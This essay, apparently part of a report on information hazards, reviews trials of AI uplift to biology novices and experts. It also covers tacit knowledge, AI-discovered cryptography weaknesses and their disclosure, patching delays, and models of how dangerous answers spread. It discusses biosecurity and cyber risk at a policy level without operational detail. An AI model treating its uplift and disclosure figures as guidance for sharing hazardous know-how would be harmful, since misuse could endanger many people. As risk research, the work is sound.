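*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems. Ten had no science background and worked through written questions, sometimes with AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer task with or without AI. AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95% confidence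 interval 2.63 to 6.87).

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, published by Jasper Götting and colleagues in 2025 and now used by AI companies to check their models. It covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the test-taker must pick all the true ones. Experts with the internet but no AI averaged about 22%. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' trial scored 5% without AI and 28% with it, so on this test AI more than compensated for the novices' lack of virology knowledge.

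The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and no AI, so the trial doesn't show that novices with AI would match experts with AI. But it does show that a recipient's own knowledge can matter very little when the task is to answer questions. On a set about molecular biology, AI models working alone scored 49%, while novices using AI scored 25%. Anyone, novice or expert, who copied the best model's answers would have scored nearly twice as high as those novices.

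On one task, though, the AI made no clear difference. Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the published paper that the task came from, and the group with AI scored 53%, while the group without it scored 58%. The researchers suspect that the paper already contained most of what the AI could have added, although refusals by some models and a mistake in the instructions make this result less reliable. If they are right, having the paper was enough to remove the uplift.

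### Working in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest trial of physical laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

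Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). So few people finished that this comparison is weak evidence for or against an effect of AI. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

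The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing the data. They estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have made no difference or even slightly reduced the chance of success, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. Even so, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

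An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), made a similar comparison among Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had never done laboratory work, but it was far too small to be conclusive.

The novices in the two main trials used many of the same models. Novices with the models beat experts at virology questions in one trial, but in the other they were hardly more likely to finish lab work than novices without them. How much an answer helps therefore depends on what the recipient still has to do after reading it.

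Neither trial provides much evidence about how uplift varies with expertise. Hong and colleagues checked whether previous biology experience changed how much AI helped participants grow cells and found no evidence that it did, but all their participants were beginners. A proper test would give the same AI to novices and experts and compare each group with similar people who lack it. OpenAI's 2024 trial did this for a written planning task, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. The biologists' accuracy improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Nobody appears to have run such a comparison in a laboratory.

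### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation for the gap between questions and laboratory work is tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by doing rather than from texts, such as riding a bicycle. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons design relies heavily on tacit knowledge. They wrote that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the world could in a sense uninvent the weapons, even if all the documents survived. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argued that state biological weapons programmes with plenty of money and written instructions still struggled to move a working process from one team to another, because much of the skill stayed with the people who had it.

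If they are right, the same text is much more useful to a trained technician than to a beginner, and more text will not remove the difference. But some kinds of tacit knowledge take much longer to learn than others. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a post for the biosecurity group SecureBio, sort laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, that adjusting a procedure to local conditions takes months to years of experience, and that diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that only expert judgement of this last kind is a serious barrier, and that the simplest routes to misuse do not need it. As evidence that the basic skills are common, they cite the roughly 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects that American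 universities awarded in 2022.

The degrees are weaker evidence than they seem, since most of those graduates had teachers and a working laboratory. Hong and colleagues' participants had a laboratory but no teachers, and about 94% did not finish in eight weeks. Still, more than half of those without AI learned to grow cells. The researchers had expected this to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor.

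People also failed for reasons other than lack of skill. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's chat transcripts and notebooks for one task, assembling DNA. In the original analysis, 56 people had asked for the correct materials and only 12 had succeeded, so the other 44 appeared to have failed at the bench. But many of them had asked for several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used the wrong pieces and four more used the wrong method, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 people could have succeeded, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%).

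The higher figure is probably too high as an estimate for everyone, because people who chose correctly may also have been better with their hands. But it shifts much of the blame from the novices to the models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. So the trial probably understates what a novice could do with current models.

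### Materials and equipment

Hong and colleagues gave every participant a fully equipped laboratory. Participants had to work out what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant items, but they did not have to buy anything, find a room or justify an order to a supplier. The trial therefore measures how much answers help people who already have everything else. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the safety report that comes with a new model) lists the difficulty of acquiring materials among the hard-to-quantify factors that separate measured uplift from real risk.

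Materials can matter more than knowledge because both are necessary. A person's chance of success is roughly their chance of getting the materials multiplied by their chance of succeeding with them. If an answer raises the second chance from 40% to 80%, someone with a laboratory gains 40 percentage points. Someone with a one in a thousand chance of getting the materials gains only 0.04 points, and no answer, however good, could raise their chance of success above 0.1%. The answer doubles both people's chances, so the leakage factor from the theory of information flow is 2 for each, which is another reason not to rely on it alone.

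Spies gave Soviet physicists a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy in 1949. A large part of those four years went into building reactors and producing plutonium, which would have been necessary even with perfect instructions and fully trained staff. The delay is therefore weaker evidence of how much tacit knowledge the work required than is sometimes assumed.

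Knowledge can partly make up for missing materials, for example when an answer explains how to manage with simpler equipment. But text can be copied for almost nothing, while someone has to make or obtain each piece of equipment. A very capable answerer could give a million people the same excellent advice without supplying any of them with a laboratory.

Forecasters seem to expect other constraints to greatly limit how much any uplift in laboratory skill raises the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports their prediction that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. One reason may be that people also need materials. Another may be that much of the existing risk comes from people who aren't novices, whose chances of success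 a novice trial does not measure.

### Could an answerer make recipients equal?

All this evidence comes from models that mostly just answered questions and were often wrong. A model that coached people step by step might supply the skill they lack. It could analyze photographs of each attempt, identify the mistake and suggest what to try next. Differences in knowledge would then shrink, and recipients would differ mainly in their materials and aims.

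For written work, this has largely happened. Götting and colleagues introduced the Virology Capabilities Test and reported that the leading model outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, identifies that model as OpenAI's o3. Anthropic's April 2026 system card gives scores of 48% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, compared with 22% for experts.

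The same card describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete procedure for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each procedure for 18 possible errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. Twelve biologists using Claude Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, significantly fewer than six biologists with only the internet. The model alone averaged 4.0 over five attempts, so in this small sample the biologists' expertise did not improve on what the model could write without them. Every procedure contained at least one fatal error, and Anthropic warns that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out.

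The test scores reflect only the part of tacit knowledge that somebody can put into words, because a person can answer the questions by reading and ticking statements. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes the result about virologists more broadly, as evidence that models have more tacit knowledge than 94% of them. The test does cover practical know-how that is hard to find in print, but a model with a perfect score might still be unable to teach a beginner to keep a sample sterile. The Beam report also treats the test as a measure of relevant knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end.

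Coaching also takes judgement about what to do next, and models are still much weaker at this than at answering questions. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects up to a decision and asked them to choose the next step. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. The researchers based these criteria on what the laboratory had actually decided, so a different but equally sensible decision would presumably have scored badly. The agents were good at interpreting earlier experiments but poor at choosing new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 similarly treats the model as able to help with known weapons but limited in how far it can substitute for scarce human expertise.

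Novices may also struggle to make use of a coach. In the laboratory trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells than people who used it less. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. (People who were struggling may also have asked more questions.) Both problems should fade as AI improves. A superintelligent AI would rarely be wrong, and it could ask the novice for any missing information.

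The argument seems mostly right for an answerer that capable. The recipient would still need only manual practice, which takes weeks if Jia and colleagues are right. An impatient or clumsy recipient would do worse than a careful one, but the gap would be small compared with the one between a beginner and a virologist today.

Coaching can make people equally capable while helping some of them much more than others. Suppose it gives everybody who has a laboratory an 80% chance of success. A novice who began at 5% gains 75 percentage points, while a specialist who began at 70% gains 10. The size of the gain is what matters to someone deciding whether to coach, so the recipient's starting knowledge would still be highly relevant. If the answerer declined to coach, the gap between novices and specialists would remain.

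The argument also concerns months of coaching, which may involve thousands of answers. It doesn't follow that any single answer is equally useful to everybody, because a specialist would already know most of the answers.

### The specialist who lacks one thing

Danger does not always fall as expertise rises. Experts have less to learn, but an answer that is useless to a novice may supply the last thing a specialist needs. An answerer who worries about novices but speaks freely to professionals may therefore overlook some of the danger.

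We can see why by assuming that an answer multiplies anyone's odds of success by 4.16, the figure Zhang and colleagues found for novices answering questions. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to experts or to physical work, so the table is only an illustration.

| Chance without the answer | Chance with it | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.3 |
| 5% | 18% | 13 |
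| 33% | 67% | 34 |
| 70% | 91% | 21 |
| 95% | 99% | 4 |

The increase is largest for someone who would succeed about a third of the time anyway. It is small for people who would almost always fail or almost always succeed, as it was for the beginner and the master safecracker. If the task is so hard that even good specialists usually fail, the people in the middle of the table are specialists.

Experts may also get more out of the same model. Anthropic asked ten biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to spend up to 16 hours planning a catastrophic biological scenario with Claude Mythos Preview. None produced a plan that graders judged both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and the model sometimes elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. Experts could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, and Anthropic concluded that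 the model multiplies abilities people already have.

The LabBench results suggest the same. The agents often chose the wrong next experiment, but a one-sentence hint showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A specialist could supply that hint. Extra knowledge doesn't always help, though. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) imitated users with increasing knowledge by adding biological detail to the prompts. The added detail did not reliably improve the agents' work with specialised software, and on one task many models seemed to do worse. A user's expertise helps only when it covers what the model is bad at, and the agents were often failing at things like handling data, which the added biology did not address.

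Some evidence points the other way. Over a dozen experts tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic, and several independently concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". One warned that this could be an illusion, because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field. The typical expert thought the model saved meaningful time, a benefit that a trial counting only successes and failures would miss.

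The time saved is growing. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's results for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Participants had 16 hours for a task, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. A team of specialists wrote the best report. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the work was still unlikely to succeed despite the time saved.

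Researchers use AI a great deal, but it helps them less with laboratory work, according to a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT that Hall describes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Novices also get less help with laboratory work, but specialists need less and are much more likely to have a laboratory. Knowledge and materials tend to go together, so the people who could use a rare and difficult answer mostly already have the equipment.

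Novices far outnumber specialists, so an answer that helps each novice a little could do more total harm than one that helps a few specialists a lot. Which group matters more depends on the answer. A clear explanation of basic technique is of some use to millions of beginners and none to a virologist, while the solution to an obscure technical problem may help only the few people stuck on it. An assessor who uses a novice as the reference recipient would judge that solution harmless.

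## How much does the danger change with defences and timing?

A defence can stop even a specialist with every necessary skill and a full laboratory. Defences can also change quickly, so an answer that would do great damage this year may do none the next, even if the same people want it. Computer security offers the best evidence, because engineers can often repair a flaw once they know about it. The most important recent case concerns cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them.

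### The weaknesses that two AI companies found

In 2026, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased AI models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government privately. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that these conversations began in the summer and that Google reported similar but lesser progress. By this account, the companies believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, but had not done so.

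On 2 December, the NSA, the American agency that breaks foreign codes and helps protect domestic ones, issued a public statement with two other agencies. They said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also urged the owners and suppliers of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It named neither the companies nor the algorithms at risk (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that eight technology companies backed the call the same day.

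On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their models had found the weaknesses. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and said they had restricted access to the findings. They also brought forward their own move to post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing earlier. The new standards use different mathematics that does not have these weaknesses.

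The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed". The same mathematical facts were true ten years ago, when, as far as is known, nobody could use them. The discovery changed who knew about them, and the warnings affected how soon people would put defences in place. A written description of the attack did not exist before 2026, so it could count as new information, but it too will become less dangerous as people replace the old systems, even though its text will stay the same.

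By contrast, on 30 November Anthropic published papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of the post-quantum standards. One paper describes an attack that would in theory run faster on a quantum computer than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic showed drafts to the government and outside cryptographers before releasing the papers for everyone to check. The joint statement says that the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to this work. Both discoveries are attacks on important cryptography, so a rule based on topic would treat them alike, even though nobody could use the published attack against a real system.

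### Who learned what

The companies and agencies told some people more than others. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. The German blog post *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026) quotes two cryptographers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, who wrote that nobody had told the organisation what the discoveries were. Mozilla still announced that it would move away from P-256, an algorithm that many websites use to prove their identity.

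Mozilla could act because "stop using this algorithm" is useful to a defender even without an explanation of how to break it. The companies could withhold the part an attacker needs and still give defenders most of what they need, which was not possible with the combination of the jeweller's safe. But the vagueness also caused problems. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda complained that the NSA's advice was frustratingly hard to interpret, and the warning set off a steep fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography.

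The two Mozilla cryptographers also suggested that well-resourced states might already pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. The agencies deny only that the threat is both immediate and widespread, so the two views are compatible. If an attack takes enormous computing power, a government might use it against a few embassies, while a criminal who learned the same method could not use it at all.

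### How much time does secrecy buy?

A flaw does harm only while an attacker can use it and somebody's system still has it. Suppose owners repair their systems at a steady rate over twelve months, starting on the day a company discovers the flaw. If the company publishes the method that day, the average system is exposed for six months. If it waits six months, half the systems are already safe and the rest are exposed for three months on average, so the overall average falls by three quarters, to a month and a half.

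This assumes that owners make repairs while the method is secret. If nobody tells them to, they will have repaired nothing after six months, and publication will do as much damage as it would have done on the first day. That is why it made sense for the agencies in December to keep the method secret while publicly urging everyone to start making changes.

The calculation also assumes that no attacker finds the flaw independently. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests that others with equally capable models could do the same. Nobody has said publicly whether the two companies found the same weaknesses, so this is only moderate evidence.

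### Flaws in ordinary software

Software flaws are much more common than flaws in cryptography, and attackers do not exploit most of them. More than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, on the French technology site Clubic. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and finds that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

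Given that share, a flaw's existence alone is weak evidence that it is dangerous. But if the share stays constant while the number of flaws doubles, the number that attackers exploit also doubles, to about 1,400. The risk also varies widely between flaws, because attackers choose those that are easy to use and present in valuable systems. An answerer that judged every request by the average risk would underestimate the danger of the flaws that attackers are most likely to ask about.

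Researchers using OpenAI and Google models in their audits found two dangerous flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use. The language's maintainers released fixes on 21 October (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches*, 2026). Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would act before website owners installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites (TechTarget, *PHP2Shell postmortem*, 2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

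Five days is a short period, and some victims may not have noticed an attack. Still, the case shows that defenders can reduce the danger before they install a fix. Taking a website offline for a day, for example, inconveniences its readers but keeps attackers from breaking into it during that time.

Project Glasswing tried to give defenders a longer head start. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was unusually good at hacking, so it gave access only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. About two months later it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. (Other access programmes raise the question of how a company can tell who is asking, which a later section takes up.)

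The organisations found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. In Anthropic's public ledger, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), so only about 4% were marked as fixed. Some maintainers may have made repairs that the ledger did not yet show, and VulnCheck's review was a critical one. But a head start protects people only if defenders can use it, and an overworked volunteer with a hundred new reports may need far more than two months.

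### A remedy can reveal the flaw

A maintainer who repairs software usually has to publish the new version. Anyone can then compare it with the old one and see which lines changed, which often shows where the flaw was. The fix therefore protects people who install it but puts everyone else in more danger. AI makes this worse by shortening the time it takes to turn the comparison into an attack.

Replacing an entire algorithm reveals less, because it suggests which algorithm is weak without showing why. Even so, people immediately began trying to infer from the NSA's advice which algorithms were weak. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded from the NSA's list of algorithms that a widely used family, which includes P-256, was probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. In *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, Hurst (2026) was less confident, because the NSA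 had recommended the same alternatives in earlier guidance and so might have written much the same list without any new attack.

Their disagreement is about how much more likely the NSA would be to write such a list if the family had a serious new weakness than if it didn't. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of such a weakness, and that the NSA would be 90% likely to write the list if the weakness existed. If the NSA would be 80% likely to write it even without a weakness, the list raises the 20% to only about 22%. If the NSA would be only 10% likely to write it without one, the list raises the 20% to about 69%. How much the advice reveals therefore depends on what the reader knows about the NSA's habits.

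Google gave a stronger clue the next day, when it announced that from March 2027 its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning on websites that rely on an authority using P-256 to sign certificates. Martin (2026) notes in *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of 'break' circulate* that Google did not explain why it had singled out this algorithm. The company may have been following the NSA's older list, but that would not explain the hurry.

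An attacker with a capable model could learn from this where to search, but not how to break anything, so it is closer to what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Defenders cannot easily avoid giving such hints, because millions of website owners have to learn what to replace.

Sometimes a very small clue is enough to reveal hidden information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, recounts how Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on Anthropic's lattice research, posted a paper's title scrambled in a way that nobody can directly reverse. By the next morning somebody had recovered the title, presumably by scrambling guesses until one matched.

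### Messages that somebody has already recorded

Repairing a system usually ends the danger from its flaw, but encrypted messages are an exception because a spy can record one today and keep it until there is a way to read it. This is usually called "harvest now, decrypt later" (House Republican Policy Committee, 2026). Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the NSA's warning that adversaries are already doing it.

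Suppose a sender's messages must each stay secret for ten years. The sender switches to safe encryption in mid-2027, and a spy who has been collecting the messages learns to break the old encryption at the start of 2030. The spy can then read seven and a half years of messages that are still sensitive, from the start of 2020 until the switch. If the sender had waited until 2030 to switch, the spy could have read ten years of them. Switching sooner protects the messages sent afterwards, but not the ones the spy already has.

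Keeping the method secret for longer does protect those messages. If the spy learns it in 2035 instead, only the two and a half years of messages sent between 2025 and the middle of 2027 are still sensitive. The method therefore remains hazardous after every sender has moved to safe encryption, until the old messages are no longer sensitive. This is a reason to keep it secret even after the repairs are complete, which is unusual in computer security.

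Digital signatures prove who sent something. A forged signature is useful only if somebody still accepts it, so the danger largely ends when browsers and other software stop accepting the old algorithm.

### Should the research stop while defences catch up?

The NSA reportedly asked the companies to pause research, which goes further than withholding their methods. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied, and the joint statement doesn't mention a pause. The sources also said that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances and the right to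 see significant findings first.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, had argued on 4 December, before the Reuters story appeared, that caution about publishing results should not become a reason to slow research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, particularly when defenders need time. But people trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. Nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay in one country or a few laboratories, so a pause leaves adversaries free to make it first. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though the argument doesn't depend on that.)

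Supporters of a pause can reply that an adversary might steal a discovery instead of making it. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would do this. Research would then shorten the adversary's work as well as the defenders'. Which side it helps more depends on how well the companies guard their findings and how far behind the adversary is. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. On those figures, a pause of that length would use up most of the lead that was supposed to make it safe.

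The case for a pause is strongest for research on the old algorithms. Defenders already know that they should abandon these algorithms, so finding another way to break them would help defenders little and give thieves more to steal. Research on the replacements is much more useful, because everyone needs to know whether they are sound before moving the internet onto them. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, examined Anthropic's lattice results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, a judgement it could hardly have made if nobody had tried to attack them.

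The NSA's proposed first look raises another difficulty. The agency protects American systems but also breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons both to repair a flaw and to leave it open for its own attacks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, thought the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research anyway.

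### When no defence can arrive in time

Giving defenders a head start works only if they can finish preparing before attackers learn the method. For illustration, the table assumes that attackers learn it one year after the December 2026 warnings.

| What needs protecting | Time to protect it | Exposure after attackers learn the method |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | About 7 months | None |
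| The slowest US government systems | Until 2035 | About 7 years |
| Equipment that nobody can update | Until someone replaces it | The rest of its working life |
| A message a spy has already recorded | Impossible | Until the secret no longer matters |

The 2035 date comes from an executive order of June 2026, which set earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. The government says it has since sped up the work. Some equipment will be harder to change than the deadlines suggest, because manufacturers build in the cryptography for the life of the device. Hurst notes that operators of military and intelligence systems may have to keep them running for decades. The NSA therefore wants buyers to insist on equipment with replaceable algorithms. This would not help with today's flaw in old devices, but it would shorten the repair period for the next flaw.

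Defences against disease take longer still. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were unusually fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, and most of the world waited longer for doses. A warning about a new biological danger could still help people to stockpile masks or improve ventilation, but these measures would protect them far less than a patch protects a website. Once a disease is spreading, however, sharing data about it can do more good than harm because defenders need it urgently, and some rules would lift restrictions on such data during an outbreak.

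If no defence is possible, the value of secrecy depends mainly on how likely others are to make the same discovery. When several laboratories are about to make it, secrecy only postpones the harm, and the delay is useful mostly for what people can do in that time. But if only one system is likely to make the discovery for decades, withholding it may prevent the harm altogether.

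## If answers spread, does the first recipient matter?

An answer given to one person may soon reach others, because people can easily copy text and nobody can take it back once it has spread. Someone who thinks that hazard belongs to information can therefore accept that knowledge, materials and defences all matter and still deny that an answerer should care who is asking. On this argument, the recipients who matter are all the people who may ever learn the answer, and that group is much the same whoever asks first. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard allows for this, because it covers risks from the potential spread of information as well as its actual spread.

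A wrong refusal is also easier to correct than a wrong answer, because the answerer can still answer later but cannot take an answer back. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) makes this point about high-risk biological data, which "can't be recalled" once it is on the open web. More than 100 researchers have endorsed limits on a narrow band of infectious-disease data, though they would let legitimate researchers use it and want governments to reassess the limits regularly. Refusals can also do permanent harm, for instance if a patient dies before a withheld result reaches a doctor.

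### One chance in a million, a million times

Suppose that each person who learns an answer has a chance q of being both able and willing to cause the harm, independently of everyone else. The chance that one recipient does nothing harmful is 1 − q, and the chance that N recipients all do nothing harmful is (1 − q)^N. The chance that at least one of them causes the harm is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^N

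The table uses a q of one in a million.

| People who learn the answer | Chance that at least one causes the harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

With a million recipients, one person on average causes the harm. The probability that at least one does is 63% rather than 100% because sometimes several people do and sometimes nobody does.

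On these figures, the first recipient matters mainly because she might pass the answer on. If there is a 1% chance that she does and that it eventually reaches a million people, the chance of harm from its spread is about 0.63%, which is 6,300 times the chance that she causes the harm herself. Her own intentions would matter more only if the chance of its spreading were below about one in 630,000. Telling a kind person who gossips could therefore be much more dangerous than telling a discreet person with doubtful motives.

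*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses the same formula to estimate how long a civilisation might last. If E people or groups have the means to end it, and each has a chance P of doing so in any year, the chance that it survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), and the median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P). As a rough guide to E, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each written at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. If all of them had the means, and each had a one in ten million chance of using it in any year, the median would be about 39 years. Nobody knows whether any technique could give them the means, so the result mostly illustrates how quickly small chances add up.

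### What the calculation assumes

The 63% figure depends heavily on the recipients' chances of causing the harm being independent. Suppose there is a 90% chance that an answer is useless to everybody, perhaps because it describes a method that looks sound on paper but doesn't work. If the answer is usable, each recipient has a one in 100,000 chance of causing the harm. The average chance per person is still one in a million, but the chance that at least one of a million recipients causes the harm falls to about 10%, because they all depend on the same unknown fact.

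Sotos writes that letting P vary around its average would only shorten a civilisation's expected survival, but this is wrong when the uncertainty is shared, as it is here. Shared uncertainty lowers the probability of at least one attack. The expected number of attacks stays the same, however, because about ten people cause the harm if the answer does work. The total danger is lower only when the harm can happen just once, as when thieves empty a safe.

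A constant q is also unrealistic. The first people to learn something dangerous are often those who went looking for it, and they are probably more capable and more motivated than the millions who come across it later. Using one group's q for both would either overstate the danger from the later recipients or understate the danger from the first ones. q should also count only the harm that the answer adds, since some recipients could have done the harm without it.

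### Easy nukes

Bostrom described a case in which differences between recipients hardly matter. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. "We can invent but we cannot un-invent," he writes, so nobody can put a black ball back.

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. An atomic bomb requires several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce, which is why only nine states have nuclear weapons. In his main example, Bostrom asks what would have happened if anybody could have made a bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

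Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had closed the physics departments, some students would have guessed the reason, and some of those would have told colleagues to impress them. An opponent of the ban might have published the secret on principle, and scientists abroad would have discovered it anyway. Confiscating the materials would have been hopeless because they were everywhere.

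In this world nearly everyone has the materials, and anyone can learn the method in a minute. Recipients still differ in their aims, but Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 in a world of eight billion, would use such a weapon whatever the punishment. He suggests that halving their number might reduce the risk from technologies of this kind by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether destroying civilisation would take thousands of attackers or just one.

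An answer that is harder to use can be just as dangerous if it enables more harm. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small bomb. But if the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, a single successful group would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't. The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that he had yet to see any data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He also worried that extreme cases make bad rules. The second objection matters a great deal to an answerer, though neither affects the arithmetic. An answerer that treated every chemistry question like the secret of easy nukes would refuse millions of people to guard against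 something that may not exist.

Bostrom also concedes that a dangerous new technology might need expertise and special equipment at first, perhaps for several years. Closer checks on people who work in certain laboratories could then reduce the risk while others prepare defences. Who receives the answer therefore matters during those years, even if the technology is a black ball.

### Most answers do not travel

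Many answers fit one person's equipment and mistakes and are of little use to others. Few people would forward an explanation of why somebody else's third attempt at an experiment failed, for example. Even a widely shared answer may leave most readers unable to act on it, because sharing the text does not pass on the skill needed to use it.

Defences can also arrive before an answer has spread far. If an answer reaches 100,000 new people a month and defenders need six months to prepare, 600,000 people learn it in time to use it. With a q of one in a million, the chance of harm is about 45%. If defenders need only one month, the chance is 9.5%.

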